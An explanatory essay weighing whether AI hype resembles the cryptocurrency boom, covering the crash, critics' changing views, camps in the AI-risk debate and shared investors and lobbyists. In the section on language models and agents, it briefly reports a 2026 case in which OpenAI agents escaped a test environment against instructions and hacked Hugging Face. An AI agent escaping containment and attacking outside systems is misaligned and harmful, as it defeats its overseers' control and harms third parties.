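# Is AI hype like cryptocurrency? The public debate between those who warn of AI risk and those who dismiss it

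## Cryptocurrency, chatbots and the people who argue about them

The comparison between artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency is an argument about how far to believe claims about AI, both promises of great benefits and warnings of disaster. It spread in early 2023, shortly after the cryptocurrency market crashed and the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Several of the writers who made the comparison, including Molly White, Amy Castor and David Gerard, were already known for exposing cryptocurrency schemes. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made it too. In its full form, the argument is that the same speculation has moved from cryptocurrency to AI, and that talk of an AI catastrophe helps to sell AI. Opponents answer that AI systems work and are improving fast, and that this is why they are dangerous.

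### Tokens and the boom of 2020 to 2022

A blockchain is a ledger, something like a spreadsheet, of which every computer in a network keeps a copy. *The crypto ecosystem* (2023), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by the world's central banks, describes how a transfer works. A party to the deal broadcasts the details to the network. Other computers, called validators, compete to check the transfer, including whether the seller owns the coin and has not already spent it. The winner adds the transfer to the ledger as part of a "block" and collects a fee in cryptocurrency. After that, nobody can alter the entry without the network's agreement. On Bitcoin, which started in 2009, validators compete by solving computational puzzles, a process called "mining", and the winner also receives newly issued bitcoin.

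A cryptocurrency token is a unit that such a ledger assigns to a holder. Bitcoins are interchangeable, and no asset backs them. A non-fungible token (NFT), by contrast, is "a unique cryptographic token" whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, according to a definition from the US patent and copyright offices that the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson quotes in *The IP of NFTs*. Many NFTs pointed to a digital picture that anyone else could still view and copy.

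*Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* (Winecoff and Lenhard, 2023) reports interviews with 29 people who worked on blockchain projects or invested in them. The interviewees hoped for "Web3", an internet whose users would own their data and money without depending on large technology companies, and for financial services for people who had none. They also admitted that the way projects raised money put the interests of different groups in conflict.

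Rising prices drew people into cryptocurrency. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, tracked the use of more than 200 trading apps in 95 countries. Between August 2015 and November 2021, the price of a bitcoin rose from $250 to $69,000, and the average number of daily users rose from around 100,000 to more than 30 million. User numbers usually rose about two months after the price did, as one would expect if people were buying because the price had gone up. Their purchases then helped to push it up further. A bubble is a period in which prices or investment rise far above what later earnings can justify, and a bitcoin has no earnings. In February 2022, four cryptocurrency companies bought advertisements during the Super Bowl.

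The first major failure, that May, was TerraUSD, a "stablecoin", or token that was supposed to stay at one dollar. Holders could exchange it for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, which worked only as long as people wanted Luna. When they lost confidence, both tokens fell to almost nothing within days. The NFT market also shrank that year, with trading volume down 97 percent by September, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

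FTX, the third-largest cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm that belonged to FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, held a large amount of a token that FTX had issued. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, which exposed an $8 billion shortfall in its accounts. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing.

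More than $1.8 trillion of market value disappeared in the crash. During both crises, the largest holders of bitcoin sold while small holders bought. Cornelli and colleagues could not see what each user had paid, so they assumed everyone bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they downloaded an app and every month after. On that assumption, the median user had invested $900 by December 2022 and lost $431. Stock markets and financial conditions outside cryptocurrency hardly changed.

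Bitcoin itself survived. Its price passed $126,000 in October 2025 and stood near $81,000 in late October 2026, so even someone who bought at the 2021 peak and still held it would have made money. But that gain came from what later buyers would pay, not from anything the coin did for its owner. Bitcoin's gain was in speculative value, which an asset has only because someone else may pay more for it later, while use value is what a product is worth to the person who uses it, whatever its resale price.

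In *The future monetary system* (2022), BIS described cryptocurrency as a system "sustained by selling coins for speculation". Central banks issue the money that cryptocurrency set out to replace, so BIS is hardly a neutral judge. Still, the industry's own evidence that cryptocurrency was useful was thin. In April 2023 an industry group, the Crypto Council for Innovation, asked for case studies of the technology's benefits and gave three examples of its own. The most important, according to BIS, was that stablecoins could deliver financial aid slightly faster than ordinary financial institutions.

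A chatbot subscription has no resale value, so people buy one for what it does or what they hope it will do. But investors can pay far too much for shares in an AI company even if its product works.

### Language models and agents

The linguist Emily Bender traces the term "AI" to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it was a marketing term from the start. People now apply it to programs that have little in common, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or transcribe speech. The dispute over whether AI hype is like cryptocurrency is mainly about large language models, the kind of program that ChatGPT users talk to.

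Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first have a program predict which fragment of a word comes next in a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers after each batch of guesses to make the next guesses slightly better. Then they train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. To reply to a user, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. The parties to the debate disagree about how much the finished model can do, which cannot be determined from the method alone.

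An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to reach a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Usually a language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A person must act on a chatbot's bad advice for it to cause harm, but an agent can cause harm directly. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes a case from that year in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

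### Two questions, four groups

This debate is easier to follow as a set of answers to two separate questions, how capable AI is and how dangerous it is. Newspapers mostly present it as a contest between two sides. The journalist Casey Newton, for example, has sorted the critics of AI into two camps.

| Group | How capable? | How dangerous? | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk advocates | Very, and improving fast | Possibly catastrophic | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger |
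| "Normal technology" | Very, but institutions set the pace of change | Seriously, though society can build defences | Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan |
| Hype critics | Much less than its sellers claim | Harmful now | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, David Gerard |
| Boosters | Very | Mainly beneficial | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |

AI risk advocates argue in public that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that this calls for action now. Many speak of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has argued this for about two decades. Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology. Phillips reports that Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI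 causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

The word "normal" in the second row misleads people. Narayanan and Kapoor introduced it in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

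In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Hanna describe AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. A weak technology can still do harm when an institution trusts it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, lists systems for triaging patients, allocating welfare benefits and choosing which employees to dismiss, and finds that sellers' claims for many such systems are unproven. Others who share this outlook point to surveillance, the use of people's work without consent and the conditions of data workers in poor countries.

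Boosters promote AI as a great benefit and usually resist limits on it. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has written that AI can "save the world". Sacks, another investor, became Donald Trump's adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency in 2025.

Other observers have counted three groups. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) does so, as does Long (2023) in *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, which sorts people into doomers, boosters and realists. Long observes that on almost any question, two of the three agree against the third. Boosters and doomers both expect very powerful AI soon, doomers and realists both want more regulation than boosters do, and realists and boosters both think that talk of extinction does harm. At the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI researcher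 Melanie Mitchell both argued that AI is no existential threat, but for incompatible reasons. LeCun thought that engineers would solve the problems, while Mitchell doubted that AI would become powerful enough in the near term to pose them.

No such map fits everyone. A reader who commented on Long's essay pointed out that it left out the heads of the large AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warn of existential risk and build the technology anyway. They belong partly in the first row of the table above and partly in the last, which causes much of the suspicion about motives. Party politics is also a poor guide to people's views on AI. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left has mostly chosen to mock or ignore AI. But in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known figure on the American left, announced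 a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, while the British socialist Richard Seymour dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit".

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them on existential risk, along with the premises behind them. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. This probably describes the dispute between boosters and AI risk advocates fairly well. It fits the hype critics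 less well, since they dispute what everyone else says about AI today. One technology podcast is also a narrow source for their views.

### Who accuses whom of hype

In this debate, hype means claims about a technology that go well beyond the evidence and attract money or attention to it. Thais uses a stricter test, counting any claim about an AI system's abilities as hype unless sound experiments or theory support it. Hardly any forecast could pass this test, and that includes forecasts that progress will soon stop.

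People in three of the four groups accuse others of hype. Hype critics accuse both AI companies and the people who warn about the companies' products. They call such warnings "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Kapoor and colleagues make a milder charge, "technological determinism", against AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and against some of the industry's fiercest critics, who they think share that belief. Boosters call the warnings a moral panic. Researchers who study present harms and those who study existential threats have also quarrelled, at times personally and in public. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes this split partly to money and rivalry, but warns against treating these as the whole explanation.

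The comparison with cryptocurrency packs several claims together, and any one of them could be true while the rest are false:

- Cryptocurrency and AI are alike in the ways that matter, so the fate of the first is evidence about the second.
- The same investors, donors, lobbyists and computer chips stand behind both.
- AI systems can do far less than their makers say.
- AI companies live on investors' hopes more than on customers' money, and the boom is a bubble.
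- Warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising, whether or not the people who give them know it.
- Those who predict that AI will soon be immensely powerful have a record no better than that of the people who predicted the triumph of cryptocurrency.

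## What the comparison says and how strong an argument it is

In December 2017 Long Island Iced Tea, a small American drinks company with no background in technology, changed its name to Long Blockchain, and its shares rose by almost 400 percent. More than five years later it had not announced any use of a blockchain. By then the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had delisted the company and charged three people connected to it with insider trading, according to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine.

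The story opens *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, which Cory Doctorow published on his blog, Pluralistic, in March 2023, though he attributes the delisting instead to a settlement over false statements to investors. He considered Long Blockchain minor compared with the cryptocurrency schemes of 2022 and thought the schemers would turn to AI next.

### The essays of 2023

Doctorow wrote that the public had stopped believing in cryptocurrency fortunes, so the people who had financed Bankman-Fried, and the swindlers who had escaped arrest, needed something else to sell. He pointed to Morgan Stanley, which had promoted cryptocurrency as a growth opportunity in 2021 and 2022 and was now describing AI as a $6 trillion one. He also thought the products were alike: "Blockchain was a solution in search of a problem. So is AI." He granted that BuzzFeed could automate its personality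 quizzes and that Spotify's playlists might become slightly less bad, but he thought all such uses together fell far short of the new internet that Bank of America analysts were promising.

His evidence was mostly about ChatGPT, which was then about three months old. It had produced a false report that a man named Alexander Hanff was dead, with a plausible link to a nonexistent obituary. The Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik had tried using it for peer review and found it no help. These are fair tests, but they cover only one product in its first months.

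Other parts of the essay have less to do with whether AI works. Doctorow found in it "all the hallmarks of a classic pump-and-dump", a swindle in which the holders of an asset talk up its price and then sell to the people they have persuaded. The first hallmark he listed was the name, since he considers AI neither artificial nor intelligent. A misleading name may count against the people who use it, but it doesn't change what the program does. He also suspected that executives who claim to fear their own products are advertising them, and he warned other critics against criti-hype.

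"Turns out it's the same grift," Amy Castor and David Gerard wrote more bluntly in June 2023, "And frequently the same grifters." They named venture capital firms that had moved from crypto to AI, among them Sequoia, which had once published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried. But they conceded that "The tech itself is interesting and does things," reasoning that chatbots and image generators could not cause so much trouble if their output were not plausible.

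They complained that text can be plausible without being true. A chatbot produces right and wrong answers in the same way, by continuing the text in a likely direction. Two experienced lawyers had filed court papers citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. A professor at Texas A&M had asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and when it answered that it might have, he gave them all zero. On this account, AI shared with cryptocurrency the danger of "human gullibility in the face of lying grifters". The similarity is therefore between the buyers and sellers, and has rather little to do with the technology itself.

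### Hassabis and White in 2024

The comparison also comes from within the AI industry. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and runs it for Google, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that AI brings with it "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", as crypto had. Alongside this remark, Sloan (2024) reports in *Is AI the new crypto?* that cryptocurrency start-ups attracted close to $50 billion in 2021 and 2022, and less than $10 billion in 2023.

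Hassabis's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Doctorow's. He regretted the hype because it "clouds the science and the research", and he wanted a more scientific approach to advanced AI because he thought the technology so important. He has an interest in distinguishing his own laboratory from the latecomers, but his position is consistent, since a field can attract many opportunists while earlier researchers go on doing good work.

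Molly White had spent years documenting cryptocurrency's failures, which gave her more reason than most people to dismiss AI. She admits that she privately wrote chatbots off after some disappointing early tests. But she distrusted her reflex to "assume it's all the same", so she made herself try them properly and described the results in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024).

She gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a draft newsletter to proofread. It listed eight problems, including four mistakes of her own and a real error in a passage she was quoting. She asked ChatGPT for a short program to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it ran after she filled in the location of her file, with no other changes. On a bigger job, building a Chrome extension, her AI coding assistant kept suggesting plausible code that did not work, until she turned it off. She compared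 the tools to an "inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern".

White found AI more broadly useful than blockchains. She did not think blockchains were useless, since they let people who distrust one another coordinate, though slowly and expensively, but she did not want most of what they are good for, such as gambling on token prices. She thought AI resembled blockchains in the harm it does. Data centres use electricity and water, the workers who label data and sift disturbing material are badly paid, writers were losing work, and people make fake images to harass others. She did not think AI's modest help with typos and code justified this harm.

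That judgement combines an account of what the models could do with a list of harms. The account describes early 2024, and later models do far more. Improvements in the models don't shorten the list, though they add benefits to weigh against it. White also warned her own side that readers who have found AI tools helpful stop trusting a critic who calls the tools worthless.

### What the same critics say now

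Gerard's view has changed the least. In June 2024 he started a site called Pivot to AI, which he pitched as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", a reference to White's catalogue of cryptocurrency disasters. In February 2026 he introduced a post about an AI agent on the software platform GitHub with the line "AI is still Crypto 2."

Doctorow has moved further, working out his current view in a series of essays that he condensed into a short book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026). In the book, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to help the machine. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) gives Doctorow's example of an Amazon delivery driver, surrounded by AI cameras, who in effect serves as an attachment to the van.

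His own summary of the book, *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), still calls the boom a stock swindle. He blames monopolists who have saturated their markets and must convince investors that they can keep growing. But he now describes the technology itself as a set of "technically interesting, sometimes useful tools", which people would call plug-ins if there were no bubble. He writes that programmers who are excited about AI "have a point", and that workers are correct whether they say it has improved their work or made it worse. He cares most about who controls the tool. He calls AI a "normal technology", the phrase that Narayanan and Kapoor made popular, though they compare it to electricity rather than to plug-ins.

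This is quite different from calling AI a solution in search of a problem. Doctorow still questions AI's usefulness. According to the same summary, he says AI outdoes people only at jobs that should not exist, such as maximising wage theft that nobody can detect. But he now puts less weight on this claim. On a podcast with Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), he argued that the most important thing about the boom is the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work that depend on it, rather than what the technology can or cannot do.

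White now applies the comparison to politics. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* (2026), she tracks both industries' election spending and finds AI companies "following the same playbook", with some of the same operatives and donors. This doesn't contradict what she wrote about usefulness in 2024, because an industry can buy influence whether its products are good or bad. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), however, Piper argues that cryptocurrency's political tactics do not work for AI, and cites a New York candidate who gained support after an AI-funded group attacked him.

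### One comparison, three claims

These writers use the comparison with cryptocurrency to make at least three claims: that investors will put money into anything with the right label, that the technology is of little use, and that its promoters do not tell the truth.

| | Are investors in a frenzy? | Is the technology useful? | Are its promoters honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorow, 2023 | Yes | Barely | No |
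| Castor and Gerard, 2023 | Yes | It "does things", mostly badly | Mostly not |
| Hassabis, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Some may not be |
| White, 2024 | Yes | Somewhat, but not enough to justify its costs | They promise far too much |
| Doctorow, 2026 | Yes, and this matters most | Sometimes | No |

They all agree about the investors, and Allbirds is now a better example of investors' behaviour than the iced tea company. Allbirds, a wool shoe maker once worth more than $4 billion, was days from closing down in April 2026 when it announced that it would rent out the kind of chips that AI runs on. It had never offered an AI product and had no experience of data centres, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Its shares rose 582 percent that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026). By June the company had a new name, Smartbird, a new chief executive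 and $100 million in financing, but still no customers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. By September the shares had plummeted, and Piancey (2026) compared the case to Long Blockchain in *The shoe company that pivoted to AI is dying*.

The parallel is close, and it is good evidence that some investors would buy shares in a failing shoe company because of the term "AI". But it is no evidence about how good language models are, because Allbirds did not have one. Its shares could have jumped in the same way whether the models were useful or worthless, as long as each buyer expected others to follow.

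Past frenzies do not settle the matter either. Sloan quotes Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, who compared the AI boom to the late-1990s boom in technology shares. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies, but people kept using the internet.

Dishonesty about a technology is also a weak guide to whether it is useful. Bankman-Fried's fraud was in FTX's accounts, and the Bitcoin ledger kept recording transfers throughout. Doctorow himself, in Pluralistic's *Bubbles are REALLY evil* (May 2026), likens AI to WorldCom, a telecoms company whose enormous fraud left working fibre-optic cable in the ground. Sincerity doesn't prove that a claim is right, either. Castor and Gerard think Yudkowsky's warnings are absurd, even though they stress that he is "completely sincere".

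A seller's character matters a great deal when nobody else can examine the goods. FTX's customers could not see its accounts, so they had only Bankman-Fried's word. Nobody can yet check forecasts of what AI will do in five years either, so it is worth asking who is making them and what they own. When a product is already on sale, a buyer can learn more by trying it than by judging the seller. But one good result does not make the seller's other claims reliable. The small program that White got from ChatGPT worked, yet the companies promising feature-length films were still promising too much.

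### How much hype should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. What counts is how much likelier the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and they concern usefulness only, not danger. Suppose that one in five heavily promoted technologies proves broadly useful. Suppose too that hype accompanies 90 percent of the useful ones and 80 percent of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 200 are useful, and 180 of those come with hype. The other 800 are useless, and 640 of those come with hype. The chance that a hyped technology is useful is then:

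180 ÷ (180 + 640) ≈ 22 percent

Taking hype into account raises the estimate only slightly from 20 percent, because on these assumptions people exaggerate about nearly everything they are trying to sell.

Now add some evidence that is five times likelier if the technology is useful, such as customers who pay for it repeatedly. Say that half of the 180 useful technologies have such customers, and a tenth of the 640 useless ones. That leaves 90 and 64:

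90 ÷ (90 + 64) ≈ 58 percent

A sceptic can dispute each input. Someone who remembers the cryptocurrency crash of 2022 might start at 10 percent instead of 20. Hype then raises the figure to 11 percent, and repeated paid use raises it to about 38 percent.

The figures for hype can also be challenged. If hype accompanied 90 percent of useless technologies but only 30 percent of useful ones, then seeing it would lower the chance that a technology is useful from 20 percent to about 8. Anyone who argues that AI must be empty because people hype it as they hyped cryptocurrency needs hype to be much more common among useless technologies than useful ones. Neither Doctorow in his first essay nor Castor and Gerard in theirs try to show this, and the internet of the 1990s is some evidence against it, because it was both hyped and useful.

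A sceptic's best objection is probably to the factor of five. Cryptocurrency also had millions of regular customers, but they were buying something to resell, so their purchases were very weak evidence that it was useful. Nobody buys a chatbot subscription to resell it, but a company may buy one because its competitors have, or because, as Doctorow puts it, an AI salesman has convinced the boss. If that happens often, paid use might be only twice as likely for a useful technology as for one that isn't, and the final figure would be 36 percent. Renewals are better evidence than first purchases because by then the boss has seen what the product does, though a boss who never measures the results may renew out of habit.

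The same is true of testimony. An investor who owns AI shares would praise AI whether or not it was useful. White would not do that, so her finding that it was "kind of useful" is stronger evidence than the same words from the investor. The designer Christina Wodtke, quoted in Willison (2025), made a related argument. She wrote that the people who built the early web looked at blockchain and walked away, and rolled their eyes at NFTs, but are now writing software with AI and enjoying it, despite the inflated claims and the venture capital. This is an anecdote about her own group, and people who tried AI and were unimpressed are harder to notice. But it does compare how the same people judged each technology, which a comparison of the two frenzies does not do.

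### The case for suspicion and where it runs out

The comparison is a useful rule of thumb for people with little time. Most readers cannot check a claim about next year's AI, but they can sometimes check who is making it and how that person's last big claim turned out. Some of the people promoting AI promoted cryptocurrency before. Sellers have also pitched both in similar terms, as technologies that are certain to arrive, will remake everything, and can be ignored only by fools. People who distrusted that pitch in 2021 and 2022 avoided the losses that many believers suffered.

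In Bayesian terms, the comparison with cryptocurrency is a reasonable argument for starting out sceptical about AI. It goes wrong if people count the same reason for suspicion more than once. "The same investors", "the same promises" and "the same hype" may all reflect one fact, that promoters go where the money is, rather than provide three separate pieces of evidence. The argument also goes wrong if people never revise their initial estimate based on what they find when they use the product.

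Distrust is also riskier in some decisions than in others. A person who wrongly refuses to buy shares misses a gain. Nearly everyone who owned no cryptocurrency could safely dismiss it, because the crash barely affected the rest of the economy. A government that wrongly assumes AI can do very little might leave its computer networks open to attack, and people did not learn how to avoid that kind of mistake from their experience with cryptocurrency.

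The main weakness of the comparison is that a token's price depends on belief, while a program can work whatever people think of it. TerraUSD collapsed when its holders lost confidence in it. White's file converter worked even though she had been inclined to think chatbots useless, and it would still run if everybody lost faith in AI tomorrow. A mathematical proof would also still hold if a computer had checked every step, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they hope to sell.

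Castor and Gerard touched on a financial side of this difference in a second essay in September 2023. Investors in "Web3" companies could sell tokens to the public through an exchange such as Coinbase. Investors in AI start-ups had no tokens, and Castor and Gerard saw no way for them to cash out except to find a "greater fool" who would pay more for the company. They meant this as a criticism of the investors, but it also means that an AI start-up has to sell either a product or itself, and a product is harder to sell if it does not work.

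Belief matters again when nobody checks the output. Castor and Gerard recall ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, whose users readily believed it had a mind. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked at how little contact with the program it took to convince them. The lawyers with the invented precedents trusted the fluent text in front of them. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its hotline staff with a chatbot four days after they had formed a union, then backtracked when the chatbot gave callers harmful advice. The September essay advises buyers to find out whether a system works before they argue about the ethics of using it. A few hours of testing would probably have caught the invented precedents and the bad advice, and it would also have shown that White's converter was sound.

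## The investors, donors, hardware and lobbyists the two industries share

Cryptocurrency money paid for AI start-ups, election campaigns against AI regulation, and some of the research and advocacy of people who think AI could kill everyone. The charge that the same people are behind both industries is therefore partly true of both those who sell AI and those who warn against it.

### Venture capital and the AI tokens

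Some venture capitalists moved from AI to cryptocurrency and later returned. *Some venture capitalists are shifting their focus and funds away from A.I* (Vanian, 2022) reported figures from PitchBook, which tracks investment deals. In the third quarter of 2021, very young companies working on Web3 or blockchain-based finance raised $1.26 billion, while very young AI companies raised $212.8 million. A PitchBook analyst explained that AI had perhaps grown more slowly than investors had hoped. The article appeared eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

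After the cryptocurrency crash, some firms changed their pitch to include AI. Castor and Gerard gave Sequoia as one example, and another was Paradigm, an investment firm that had specialised in cryptocurrency and broadened its focus to include AI in 2023. They also quoted Jeremy Allaire, whose company Circle issues a stablecoin, as saying that AI and blockchains "are made for each other". These examples don't show how much money moved from cryptocurrency to AI, and much of the money for AI came from elsewhere. Amazon and Google, for instance, offered Anthropic up to $6 billion between them in the autumn of 2023, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and neither company had made its fortune in cryptocurrency.

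Other promoters tried to sell both at once. In *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, Breitman (2023) predicted three kinds of AI-themed token: tokens to pay for access to a model, tokens to reward people for handing over personal data, and tokens that simply had "AI" or "GPT" in the name. Breitman co-founded the cryptocurrency Tezos, so she was criticising her own industry, and she called the two fields "basically unrelated". Academics from Yale, Harvard, Princeton and other universities later surveyed the possible links, and their findings mostly supported her view. According to Gizmodo's *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*, they found that most of the ways cryptocurrency might help AI were still only ideas, but that there was better evidence that AI could help cryptocurrency, for example by detecting fraudulent transactions.

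### Worldcoin

Sam Altman has promoted both AI and cryptocurrency. In 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive, he co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb. The software compares each scan with earlier ones to prevent anyone from registering twice. From July 2023, the project gave people in many countries a cryptocurrency token for registering.

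Its stated purpose is to prove that an online account belongs to a real, unique person. Someone with thousands of fake accounts can swing a vote or collect the same benefit thousands of times, and AI makes fake accounts more convincing. Altman therefore runs one company whose products worsen this problem and co-founded another that offers to solve it.

Bankman-Fried invested in Worldcoin. Breitman objected to Worldcoin paying poor people for their biometric data. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023 over privacy concerns, and in 2026 Gizmodo noted reports of layoffs at the company. Worldcoin is a fair reason to check Altman's forecasts carefully, but not to doubt that ChatGPT works.

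### From mining to AI data centres

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. Its founders were commodity traders who mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, originally made for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which suits both mining and neural networks. After cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, the company began renting its GPUs to other users, and it took its present name in 2019. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining, which required solving puzzles, with a system in which validators put up coins as a deposit. The GPUs that had mined it lost their main use. CoreWeave listed on the stock market in March 2025 and raised $1.5 billion.

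CoreWeave's founders could reuse their experience of running large numbers of GPUs, but most of the mining equipment was little use for training large language models. A mining card works on its puzzle almost alone, so a miner can attach it to a cheap computer with a slow connection. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. This requires chips with much more memory, very fast links between them and heavier cooling, all of which CoreWeave had to buy new.

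Bitcoin miners could reuse even less of their hardware, because their machines contain chips that perform a single mathematical function and cannot run a language model. But the miners had sites with large electricity connections, which a new data centre might wait years to get. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, agreed in 2024 to refit some of its sites and host CoreWeave's GPUs there. CoreWeave offered about $9 billion for the whole company in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down. The two industries therefore share electricity supplies and some companies more than they share chips. Nvidia is the main overlap in chips, since it sold GPUs to Ethereum miners and then to AI companies, though it sold them to video gamers before either.

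### David Sacks's joint post

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose Sacks as "czar" for both AI and cryptocurrency. The post was new, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), and Trump called the two areas "critical to the future of American competitiveness". Sacks's brief included working on a legal framework under which the cryptocurrency industry "can thrive in the U.S.", as quoted in a critical letter to him that the Senate Banking Committee published in 2025. In January 2025 Trump also made him chair of a working group on digital assets.

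Sacks had investments in both industries. Fortune (2025), citing a government ethics memo, reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of which was his own. That June, Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling his stakes in AI companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These sales reduced his direct conflicts of interest, but he still had ties to other investors.

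David Sacks is no longer the AI and crypto czar. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported in March that he had used up the 130 days a special government employee may serve. He moved into a leadership role on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members, according to The Daily Signal, include Marc Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He still has influence. In September 2026, CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

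Sacks is also linked to a lobbying group through his venture capital firm, Craft. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which opposes AI regulation, are executives at Craft. Craft replied that it does not fund or take part in the group, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. It set up a political action committee and dissolved it without raising or spending anything.

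### Fairshake and Leading the Future

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC is Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake collects an enormous fund, punishes candidates who favour regulation and rewards friendly ones in both parties. Cryptocurrency committees spent $130 million in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat that year.

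Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, copied Fairshake's method. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was also one of Fairshake's main donors, and the political strategist Josh Vlasto worked for both committees. This overlap is the best evidence for the claim that the same people are behind both industries.

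The AI industry, however, split into two camps. A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards with money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The attacks may have won Bores some support, as Piper argued, but he came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future got little of what it wanted.

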